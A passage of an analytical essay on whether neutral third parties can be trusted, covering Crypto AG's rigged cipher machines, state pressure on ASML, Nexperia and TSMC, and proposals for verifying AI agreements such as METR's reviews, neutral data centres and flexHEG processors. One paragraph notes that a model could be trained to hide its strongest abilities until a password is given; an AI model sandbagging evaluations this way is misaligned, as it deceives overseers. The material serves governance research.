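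The BND paid his million-dollar bail after the White House refused to let the CIA pay half. The company dismissed him soon after he came home, and in 1994 he said on television that the BND was behind the company. Crypto AG denied the charges. When the *Baltimore Sun* reported in 1995 that the NSA had been involved in the company's designs, the chief executive blamed "disgruntled employees" and called the rest "pure invention". A later chief executive argued that the secrecy of the Liechtenstein holding company made outside influence impossible.

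The affair frightened the German government, which was also uneasy about spying on its European partners and about the company's falling profits. In December 1993 the BND agreed to leave the partnership, and in June 1994 it handed over its shares, valued at $17.1 million. Widman had seen joint ownership as a way for the two services to check each other's conduct. BND officers later claimed that the CIA had altered some of the machines so that Germany could no longer read the messages they encrypted, but according to the CIA's history, the agency kept sharing what it learned.

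Published encryption standards and cheap software gradually took away Crypto AG's market. In 2018 the owner broke up the company, ending the CIA's involvement. A Swedish entrepreneur, Andreas Linde, bought the brand and the international business, possibly without knowing who the seller was.

### What Swiss intelligence and ministers knew

The Swiss Strategic Intelligence Service knew from autumn 1993 who owned Crypto AG and that it exported machines with weak encryption. But it told the federal police, who were then investigating Bühler's allegations, that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company. The police questioned Bühler again and interviewed twenty other people. Only two could describe any manipulation, and the police could trace the ownership no further than a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital. In 1997 they gave the company, at its request, a letter summarizing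 their fruitless inquiry.

GPDel found no sign that politicians had obstructed the police. The police had investigated honestly, but another part of their own government had misled them, and their failure to find anything suited the company.

After 2001 the Swiss intelligence service obtained technical details of the weak machines with American consent and used them to read foreign messages. GPDel, the parliamentary delegation that oversees the intelligence services, concluded that this amounted to cooperation with the American services and made the Swiss authorities jointly responsible for what Crypto AG did. It considered the cooperation lawful but thought the service was wrong not to tell any defence minister before Viola Amherd, who first heard of the matter in August 2019. Only the heads of the service and one or two colleagues at a time had known. In 2017 the director of its successor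 agency refused to accept a written note on the subject.

The CIA history includes an allegation that an earlier defence minister, Kaspar Villiger, learned of the company's true ownership in the 1990s from Georg Stucky, a member of parliament on its board. Stucky told GPDel that he had not known who owned the company. Villiger thought he had probably spoken to Stucky about the company but did not remember hearing about its owners. GPDel could not settle the matter. According to Swissinfo, GPDel saw the long concealment as evidence of weak supervision by the Federal Council, the Swiss government.

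The government replied in the Bundesrat's *Fall Crypto AG* (May 2021). It agreed that the intelligence service should have informed ministers, and promised criteria for deciding which operations they must hear about. It denied that it had failed to see the political importance of the case. Federal prosecutors had meanwhile closed a criminal investigation into the company's exports. They assumed that the machines had been weak, but found that the cooperation with foreign services had a sufficient legal basis from 2002 onwards.

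There is no serious doubt that the company was captured, although the capture did not extend to most of its employees. Swiss intelligence tolerated the operation from 1993 and later shared in its benefits. The CIA assumed that people in the company had kept Swiss officials informed before then, but an assumption in a foreign service's files is weak evidence. We cannot say that the elected government as a whole approved the operation, because its own officials hid it from the government.

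Switzerland's neutrality would have helped the operation even if no Swiss official had known about it. GPDel observed that companies on Swiss soil benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, which makes them attractive cover for foreign services. The Bundesrat answered that Switzerland had not broken the Hague Convention of 1907 on the rights and duties of neutrals, since the case involved no state restrictions on countries at war. It added that hardly any foreign government had complained. But a state can fulfil its duties as a neutral while a company on its territory deceives customers around the world. Gretag was also Swiss and refused to cooperate, so buyers could infer very little about either firm from its Swiss address.

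### What a buyer can learn from a finished device

In 1977 a former head of research at Crypto AG told the Swiss federal police that the company was building weaknesses into its machines for its German and American owners. Army specialists recommended examining a suspect machine from abroad, but they did not get one until 1982, from a neighbouring country. A year later they reported that they could neither prove nor conclusively refute the charge. The machine's circuit did not match the user manual, which could have been a mistake or a sign of tampering.

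A buyer with good engineers can check whether a finished device follows a published method, measure what it transmits and look for known weaknesses. Choosing units at random stops the maker from supplying a specially cleaned one for the test. None of this shows that the device has no hidden function. If it misbehaves only after receiving one secret sequence of 128 bits, a tester who tried a billion sequences a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Taking the device apart may reveal the circuit, but an expert still has to recognise that a design choice is a weakness, which even Crypto AG's own engineers sometimes failed to do.

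The Swiss government protected itself better than most of Crypto AG's other customers did. GPDel found that Crypto AG had never supplied the government with weak machines, and that Swiss specialists had found and repaired flaws in several device types. GPDel attributed this to the government's expertise in breaking ciphers and its influence over suppliers that developed their products in Switzerland. It therefore recommended that the government buy encryption only from domestic firms. But it reported that another Swiss manufacturer, which Crypto Museum names as Omnisec, had sold insecure equipment to the federal administration, including the intelligence services.

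The Bundesrat promised to follow the recommendation only as far as possible. It noted that it could not inspect how Apple builds encryption into officials' phones, and that even domestic producers could not guarantee control of every part. Only one Swiss-controlled firm still offered encryption products, and no purchase contract could stop its owners from selling the firm to foreigners. Buyers therefore have to keep checking who owns the manufacturer, even after they have checked the device.

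Arms control is harder still, because two rivals have to trust the same device. When an instrument examines a nuclear warhead, the inspectors need to be sure that it would detect a fake, and the host needs to be sure that it isn't recording the weapon's design. Engineers have tried to satisfy both with an information barrier, which takes in the full measurement and releases only a yes or a no. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later built prototypes together. No treaty has yet used one to verify a warhead. The reasons are partly political, since no agreement has required such measurements, but neither side has found a simple way to be sure that the other hasn't altered the complex electronics.

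One response is to use simpler electronics. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype device for warhead inspections around a processor from the 1970s. The processor's designers could hardly have planned to sabotage such inspections decades later, and each side has only a few thousand transistors to examine. An advanced AI chip has tens of billions or more, which is one reason some proposals for verifying AI agreements try to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust.

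## ASML and Nexperia: manufacturers in a third country under open pressure

Crypto AG's owners had to hide their identity because customers would have left if they had known it. But a government can also pressure a foreign manufacturer openly, by changing what the firm may sell, buy or own. This has happened to two Dutch companies, ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips, and Nexperia, which makes simple chips for cars and household electronics. Their cases matter because an AI agreement might rely on a similar firm to make chips or sensors that two rivals trust, and to keep them working for years, although neither company was checking an agreement or supplying equipment to anyone who was.

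### Why only ASML makes the most advanced machines

A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a coated silicon wafer. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer, and the factory repeats the process dozens of times to build up a chip. The finest line the machine can print is roughly

k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and k depends on the factory's process. ASML's best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35, while its standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and 0.33. With k at 0.3, the finest line is about 43 nanometres wide with DUV and about 12 with EUV. A factory can print finer patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and spoils more chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has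 made fairly advanced chips this way.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine operates in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A laser produces the light by striking about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. ASML spent about two decades making this reliable, partly with money from its customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC. The German firms Zeiss and Trumpf supply the mirrors and the laser, and an ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source. The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon, which also make lithography machines, gave up on EUV. In late 2025 the press reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

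### From one cancelled sale to a wider ban

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer that press reports identified as SMIC. According to accounts published in early 2020, American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. US law normally covers a foreign product bound for China if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, but an audit found that ASML's machine contained less. The officials then lobbied the Dutch government. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019, and the White House gave Rutte an intelligence report about it in July. The licence expired that summer, and the Dutch government did not renew it.

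These accounts describe persuasion rather than an explicit threat, and the Dutch may have shared the American worry about Chinese military use. But Washington also had ways to reach ASML without Dutch consent, and it used them more often in later years:

- **American content.** At the 25 per cent threshold, a $150 million machine can contain $37.5 million of controlled American parts and stay outside US control. Washington can lower the threshold for a particular product, and at zero a single controlled part is enough.
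- **American technology.** The foreign direct product rule covers certain goods that a company makes abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts.
- **American people.** In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from helping advanced chip plants in China without a licence. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers.

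In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed in talks with Washington to tighten their own export controls. From that September ASML needed a Dutch licence to export its more advanced DUV machines. In October the United States set the content threshold at zero for two less advanced models if they were going to advanced chip plants in China, so ASML needed American permission to ship these Dutch machines there. The Netherlands regained control of the licences in September 2024 by adopting the American restriction. It required its own licence for the same models, and Washington left the decisions on them to The Hague.

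### China's replies and the bill of 2026

Chinese diplomats warned the Dutch government that the restrictions would damage relations. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their new rules, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. It did not name the Netherlands as the reason, and the measure affected many countries. China also financed its own toolmakers, and its chip plants bought as many unrestricted DUV machines as they could. China did not cut off ASML, probably because it had nowhere else to buy the machines.

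Pressure from Washington grew in 2026. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the MATCH Act, a bipartisan US bill that would give allies 150 days to make their own limits on sales and repairs of advanced chipmaking equipment in China as strict as the American ones. If an ally missed the deadline, the US Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on its companies' equipment. Support for the bill, and with it the risk to ASML's business, grew after reports linking the former chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia to a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China, although ASML had no part in the scandal.

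The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners", and trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reported that the bill would also bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers. American lawmakers wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill in December, and the Dutch cabinet was preparing in case it passed.

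According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. But ASML is becoming less dependent on China, which provided nearly a third of its revenue in 2025, according to Stanciuc, and which ASML expects to provide about a fifth in 2026. Each restriction that reduces these sales also leaves China with less to threaten. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that a ban would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. He has a commercial interest in making this argument, but customers who cannot rely on a supplier do have a reason to replace it.

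The servicing ban would matter most for a maker of verification equipment. An inspectorate can buy its instruments before a dispute begins, but it will still need spare parts, software updates and engineers afterwards. If a government blocks these, the instruments will gradually fail and inspectors will have less to report, even though nobody has falsified a reading.

### How Nexperia came under three governments' orders

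Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, grew out of Philips's chip business. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics group, bought it between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain and ships them to Asia, where workers cut them into chips, package them and test them. About 70 per cent of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan in southern China before the dispute, according to a manager there quoted in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

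From late 2023, Nexperia's European managers talked with the Dutch economics ministry about making the company less dependent on China. According to DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025), they wanted an independent supervisory board and a Western shareholder. Zhang Xuezheng, who founded Wingtech and ran Nexperia, called the plans "unacceptable". Washington had meanwhile put Wingtech on its entity list of foreign companies that need special licences to receive American goods and technology.

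The dispute then moved very quickly.

| 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 June | US officials discussed Zhang's position with Dutch officials |
| 29–30 September | A new US rule extended the restrictions on listed companies to any firm they own by half or more, which included Nexperia |
| 30 September | The Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, took the power to block decisions by Nexperia that could harm its production, knowledge or survival |
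| 1–7 October | The Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, suspended Zhang and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator |
| 4 October | China required licences for exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants |
| 1 November | The United States and China announced that these exports would resume |
| 10 November | The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year |
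| 19 November | Karremans suspended his order, but the court's measures stayed in force |

Karremans relied on the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used before. His order left Wingtech as the company's owner and allowed production and exports to continue.

China's export block soon affected car factories, because a carmaker cannot finish a car if even a cheap chip is missing. Al Jazeera's *The Netherlands suspends takeover of Nexperia, easing tensions with China* (2025) reports that Honda and Nissan cut production and that Mercedes-Benz found short-term supplies elsewhere. The Netherlands therefore heard from worried governments and industries across Europe, although none of them had acted against China.

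Karremans presented the suspension of his order as a response to Chinese goodwill. But in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' letter of 19 November 2025, he also told parliament that suspending it would help the talks with Beijing. China had obtained the suspension within seven weeks, but the court's measures did not depend on the minister, so Wingtech did not regain control. In a Tweede Kamer debate, a member of the pro-European party Volt accepted the need to intervene but called the execution messy. The member also noted that, less than a week before suspending the order, Karremans had told *The Guardian* he would do it all again.

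### Zhang's conduct or American pressure

The minister, Karremans, told parliament in a letter of 14 October that he had acted because Zhang was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). The November letter adds that there were plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites once the transfer had gone far enough. Karremans also wrote that he had acted without instructions from any country and without consulting any.

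The court papers support part of the case against Zhang. DutchNews.nl reports that Nexperia had to order $200 million of wafers from another of his companies, although it needed only about a third of that. Judges found that this "bordered on recklessness". The supplier was also in financial difficulty, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

The same papers include minutes of the 12 June meeting, in which US officials called Zhang's continued presence "problematic" and added, "It is almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced." The timing is also suggestive, because Karremans acted one day after it became clear that the American restrictions would cover Nexperia (van Gerven 2025, *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*).

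Karremans's denial and the minutes can both be accurate. Washington did not need to instruct him, because it had set a rule that would hurt Nexperia and had made clear that the company would almost certainly have to remove Zhang to escape it. The rule may also have influenced Zhang. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* cites signs that he changed strategy under the threat of sanctions, stopped honouring agreements with the ministry and restricted the European managers' powers. If so, American pressure helped cause both the conduct that alarmed the Dutch and their response to it. The available evidence cannot show whether Karremans would have intervened without the American rule, but the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) confirms that he was trying to get Nexperia exempted from it.

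The Dutch government was more involved in the court case than it first suggested. The same update described the suspension of Zhang as "completely separate" from the minister's order. Karremans acknowledged in the Ministry of Economic Affairs' letter of 3 December 2025 that the state had joined the case and supported the directors' requests, because the measures they wanted would reduce the danger he was trying to avert. The judges still made their own decision, and said in February 2026 that the minister's order had played no role in it. They also said that Wingtech's subsidiary still owned the shares.

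Beijing called the Dutch action "improper interference", and the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called it "robbery in legal disguise". Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, arguing that the first measures were improper because the judges had adopted them in a day without hearing its side. That is a fair complaint about the first day, but the court held an emergency hearing within a week and another in January 2026. Wingtech's claim of discrimination also has some basis, since the American rule applied to Nexperia only because of who owned it. But the wafer orders would have been a conflict of interest whatever the nationality of the man responsible for them.

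### Two courts and a divided company

In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation into Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended. By then the company had split. The European side had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plants, which no longer followed its instructions and began to find wafers elsewhere.

In May, Wingtech sued in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control over Nexperia, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). In August it announced that the Dongguan court had frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company. Nexperia responded with a $2 billion claim against Wingtech and three other defendants, accusing them of setting up a competing supply chain in China, according to Li's *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival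 chip supply chain* (2026).

On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and not to obstruct Nexperia's business. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that fines for breaching the order can reach €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. A manager in Dongguan could face a Dutch fine for doing what a Chinese court permits.

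The court-appointed officials who run Nexperia may now look for new investors. Wingtech says they proposed leaving it with Nexperia's Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, which it calls "expropriation". The officials deny that this is their aim and say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's stake. They also warn that returning control to Wingtech could endanger the company because of export controls in several major countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones the US ownership rule until 10 January 2027. A suspended rule can still influence who runs a company, because any owner has to plan for its return.

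Both sides have suffered heavy financial damage. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) puts Nexperia's revenue for 2025 at $2.04 billion, so the one-off losses equalled more than half of that year's revenue. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026.

### Four ways to put pressure on a manufacturer

A foreign government can reach a firm through its home state, its foreign parts and software, its customers, or its plants abroad.

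| | ASML | Nexperia | TSMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home state | The United States pressed the Netherlands to refuse export licences | US warnings preceded the Dutch order, and Chinese pressure preceded its suspension | Taiwan depends on American arms, and China claims the island |
| Foreign parts and software | American content and technology bring machines under US law | The ownership rule threatened its access to controlled American goods | It needs ASML's machines and American tools |
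| Customers | China provides about a fifth of sales | Carmakers stopped production and their governments sought a settlement | American firms provide most of its revenue |
| Plants and staff abroad | US rules restrict its American employees | China controlled exports from its main packaging plant | It has plants in China and the United States |

A firm that is well protected in one respect can still be exposed in another. ASML has no real competitor, but that gives Washington more reason to control it, since buyers cannot get the technology elsewhere if ASML's exports are banned. Nexperia's products are simple and other firms make similar ones, yet carmakers could not replace them within weeks.

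Governments applied most of the pressure on ASML and Nexperia in public, and it affected who could buy, who could get repairs and who was in charge. Nobody is known to have made ASML sabotage a machine or Nexperia change a chip's design. If either firm had been making verification equipment, the pressure would most likely have led to missing data rather than a false finding of compliance. A new owner could still alter designs later, as happened at Crypto AG.

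Such exposure can arguably keep a firm neutral, because two powers that can each ruin it have a reason to leave it alone. Nexperia offers some support for this, since Washington and Beijing both suspended their measures once the damage spread. But they did so only after factories had stopped, and the truce did not reunite the company. ASML also depends more on the United States than on China, because it can survive losing its Chinese customers but cannot build an EUV machine without its American light source.

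### Could both sides trust TSMC?

TSMC makes only chips designed by other firms, such as Nvidia. Its factories rely on ASML's EUV machines and on other equipment from the United States and Japan. If rivals wanted trusted chips for checking AI agreements, TSMC would be the obvious manufacturer because of its share of the most advanced production. All four forms of pressure already apply to it.

In May 2020 the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made for the Chinese company Huawei with American equipment. TSMC stopped accepting Huawei's orders and ended shipments that September, although Huawei had provided about 14 per cent of its revenue the year before. In late 2024, after a TSMC chip was found in a Huawei AI processor, the United States told TSMC to stop supplying advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. TSMC's plant in Nanjing also needs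 American permission to import American tools.

US rules also make chip factories vet their customers, by presuming that an advanced chip falls under strict controls unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule of 19 November narrowed the ways a manufacturer can show this when the chip's designer is not on a US list of approved or authorised firms. TSMC would need the trust of both Washington and Beijing, but it therefore already vets customers under US rules, which makes it hard to present to Beijing as neutral.

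China has less commercial influence over TSMC, since American customers provide about three-quarters of its revenue. But China claims Taiwan as its territory and holds large military exercises around it. Because the island imports nearly all its energy, a blockade could stop TSMC's production without an attack on its factories. A blockade would also cut off chips that Chinese companies use, so it would be a poor way to get a small favour, such as a hidden change to one design. The US government would have to worry more about spies inside the company, or about who would control the factories after a war.

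TSMC's chips could still be used in verification, but both governments would have to examine them rather than rely on the manufacturer's neutrality. A neutral data centre elsewhere would face the same problem, because it would still need chips and a government's permission to receive them. The American rule of November 2026 added licence requirements for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, some of which might otherwise be plausible hosts.

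## Which neutral parties AI verification proposals rely on

As of December 2026, political leaders have called for international oversight of AI, but no AI treaty has an inspectorate. The outsiders who check advanced AI developers come mostly from private organisations and need the developers' permission. Researchers have proposed stronger arrangements for agreements between rival states, including neutral data centres, tamper-resistant processors and several overlapping checks. Most of these arrangements still need someone both sides trust.

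### Reviewers who work by invitation

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, has some of the deepest access of any reviewer. In October and November 2026 it published three reviews of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

The first was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but changed none of their conclusions.

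The other two reviews drew on much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company had also signed a White House accord in which AI developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

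METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

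This reason is plausible, since competitors could use a description of how a company speeds up its research. But readers can't tell whether a particular redaction protects a secret or spares the company embarrassment. METR reduced the problem by keeping the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and outsiders can't check METR's interpretation against the evidence.

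The reviews do not read like the work of a captured organisation. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes another disagreement. In its public August report, Anthropic said the acceleration from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

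According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work, though the company supplied free use of its models. METR's *Updates* page reports commitments of around $71 million from funders in the six months to August 2026. METR is therefore in a better position than the Gujarat auditors, who were paid by the plants they inspected. But it still needs developers to give it access again, so it could lose by displeasing them. The h in the bribery condition for auditors, which stood for future business, would here stand for future access.

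*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Such ties would matter in an audit, but they do not show that anyone softened a finding. Revocable access is the more serious weakness, and METR's staff could not remove it however well they behaved.

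How much redaction matters also depends on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI withheld little that was important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. The November assessment concerned the speed of research, which is much closer to a company's commercial advantage. Inspectors verifying an agreement between states might have to check this kind of information. If the inspected state could redact the evidence, its rival could not test the inspectors' conclusion.

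A reviewer with access to several competitors also becomes a target for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public AI models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a foreign intelligence service would have more patience and money.

### A data centre that both sides guard

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) proposes a way to test a state's AI work without showing it to the rival. The inspected state keeps training and running models in its own data centre. Equipment there turns records of the work into cryptographic commitments, short codes that fix what a record contained without revealing it. The verifying state receives these codes as the work proceeds. A record changed later will no longer match its code.

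The tests take place in a neutral data centre controlled by a third state or an international institution. The inspected state brings its encrypted records and the verifying state brings its tests, which may also be secret. Computers at the site check the records against the codes, run the tests, give the results to both sides and delete the data. They use confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that hides data even from whoever operates the machine. Each side can review the software before it runs.

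Both states also inspect and monitor the building, and nothing normally enters or leaves unless both agree. Ideally, the site would be in a country not strongly aligned with either. An attacker might still break in and steal secrets, so each state could reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device there that holds data, without asking the other.

A state that expects to fail a test could abuse that right by claiming to see a threat and wiping the machines, which would leave no finding. The test can be repeated if the inspected state brings the records again, since it should still have them and the verifying state still has the codes. If the inspected state refuses, the verifying state at least knows which side is holding up the check.

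### One bit from a human assessor

Some questions are too open for an automated test, so Harack and colleagues consider letting human assessors see selected data inside the neutral data centre. The inspected state would have to approve what they see. Each assessor could then send out one bit per judgment, a yes or no on whether the material complies. One low-tech way to send it would be a flag that both sides can see from far outside the building.

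Assessors' memories can't be wiped like a computer's, so assessors might have to accept a ban on working for any state or major AI company for some years. In the most sensitive cases, they might spend years living and working in an isolated place, though the proposal describes this as unworkable in most situations.

Assessors can send out very little, since a thousand yes-or-no judgments would convey at most 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text. But a few bits can be valuable if the questions are well chosen, because twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one possibility among a million. Harack and colleagues give the example of a secret test of whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. The verifying state would learn about a weakness in its rival's forces and nothing about compliance.

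The inspected state therefore needs a way to check the tests, and the verifying state needs to know that this check is fair. The proposal calls this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem and does not claim to solve it. It suggests, among other measures, public programs for examining secret tests, comparisons between tests written by different states, and assessors from neutral countries who could see more of the private code. The last suggestion again relies on individual people as trusted third parties.

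A one-bit report also makes a corrupt assessor harder to catch. The inspector accused over the tanker *Essex* left forms and figures that investigators could compare with other records, but an assessor who sends out a false "yes" leaves no reasoning to examine. The site could keep the reasons under seal for a later review, but either state could destroy them by using its right to wipe the machines. Having several assessors judge the same material separately would be safer.

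Even honest assessors using machines that nobody has tampered with can clear a model that breaks the rules. A developer might train a model to hide its strongest abilities until someone types a password, and the usual tests might then find nothing wrong. Testing at a neutral site prevents tampering but doesn't make the test any better at detecting violations.

Harack and colleagues take no position on whether an international institution should run the system, leaving that question to what they call "a well-established field". That field's record includes the Korean commission and UNSCOM, so who hires, pays and dismisses the assessors could decide whether the site is neutral. They also describe indirect verification, in which an international body checks how well each country's own regulator applies the rules. Inspected states would probably prefer this because it protects their secrets,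 but the inspector would then be a regulator that works for the inspected state.

### How much power does the host gain?

Harack and colleagues argue that, data security aside, hosting a neutral data centre would give a country little or no diplomatic or military power. This is fairly convincing for a small site that only runs tests, because the host would not see the data if the protections worked, and both rivals would keep their own computers at home.

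However, the same report acknowledges that a host could seize the site by force, restrict which people and equipment enter, and monitor the signals that leave it. Even without seizing the site, a host could disrupt its work by refusing a visa to a technician needed for repairs, just as Syria stalled the OPCW by refusing a visa to one expert.

Who benefits from such a delay depends on whether the tests come before or after a model's release. If a state may not release a new model until the site has cleared it, each week of delay hurts that state, so its rival has a reason to bribe or threaten the host. If the tests come after the release, delay hurts the verifying state, so the inspected state has that reason instead. In both cases the host could sell a delay, even though it has no access to the data.

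Hosts would have far more power under a larger version of the plan, so the claim that they gain little does not apply to it. Harack and colleagues suggest that states might gradually move a share of their AI computing to neutral countries, so that they would lose the use of those chips if they left the agreement. This would make their promises more credible, but the host would hold expensive and strategically important property that belongs to both rivals.

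Their remedy is to set up several sites in different countries, so that no host can extract concessions by threatening to close one. This works if the other sites have spare capacity. For three sites to withstand the loss of one, each must be able to handle half the work, so the states must build one and a half times the capacity they need. Several sites can also repeat an important test, which makes it harder to falsify the result by corrupting one site.

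Using several sites makes the records harder to keep secret. If every site receives them and a spy has a 5 per cent chance of getting into each one, the chance that at least one of three sites leaks is about 14 per cent. The sites may also be less independent than their locations suggest, because a single government's export rules could cut off chips and spare parts for all three.

### Replacing the institution with a processor

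Petrie and colleagues designed flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) to replace a trusted third party. Each AI chip would have a guarantee processor that monitors how the chip is used, and a tamper-resistant enclosure would protect the chip and the processor. The processor could confirm that a training run had stayed within an agreed limit without revealing the model, or stop the chip from exceeding the limit.

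A guarantee processor has no career or salary through which someone could influence it, but the people who design, make and update it could still make it work against one of the parties.

The design is the easiest part to protect. Petrie and colleagues want it to be fully open, so that experts on both sides could look for hidden weaknesses, which Crypto AG's customers could hardly do. But a published design does not prove that a factory followed it. Someone would have to scan a finished chip and check that its layout matches the design, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list as an open research problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

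Who makes the processor depends on how advanced it has to be. According to Harack and colleagues, verifying a leading-edge chip would mean closely observing the companies that design and produce it, which guard their methods fiercely. States could instead use simpler chips from older factories, or accept that they cannot rule out a backdoor. Many more companies can make the simpler chips, so no single one would be as important as TSMC. But a chip that inspectors can easily understand may also be easier for an attacker to modify.

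Updating a guarantee processor is probably the hardest part. If nobody could change it, it would soon be out of date, but anyone able to install new software could undo everything inspectors had checked. States could require several parties to approve each update with a digital key. Harack and colleagues discuss the same arrangement for licences that let chips run. If every keyholder must approve, each has a veto, and destroying one key would prevent any further approvals. If fewer approvals are enough, a state may have to accept software it has rejected.

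A veto over updates would be especially useful to a state that wants to cheat. If it found a flaw that let it evade the processor, it could block the other side's proposed repair by objecting that the new software might contain a backdoor. An honest state could reasonably raise the same objection, so nobody could infer cheating from it.

FlexHEG would not fully replace guards and inspectors either. AI chips often fail, and Harack and colleagues expect that an inspector would have to watch whenever someone opened an enclosure to replace a chip. They also assume that a great power with unrestricted physical access might defeat any hardware protection. FlexHEG would still narrow the inspector's task from judging what a secret model can do to checking that nobody has opened an enclosure.

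### Six layers with shared foundations

Baker and colleagues prefer not to depend on any single device or institution. They describe six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, drawing partly on 18 expert interviews. Each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed, and they call the six "largely independent". The right-hand column of the table below covers how capture could affect each layer.

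| Layer | What it does | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Record traces of a chip's work for confidential analysis | The chip's designer or factory |
| Network taps | Intercept data between chips and compare them with the declared work | The maker of the taps, or whoever guards the computers that analyse the data |
| Analog sensors | Measure power use and similar signals, while other computers repeat some of the declared work | The maker of the sensors, or whoever guards those computers |
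| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations in confidence | The inspected state, through selection or threats |
| Interviews | Let inspectors question staff | The inspected state, in the same way |
| National intelligence | Uses spies, intercepted messages and hacking | The government that runs the agency |

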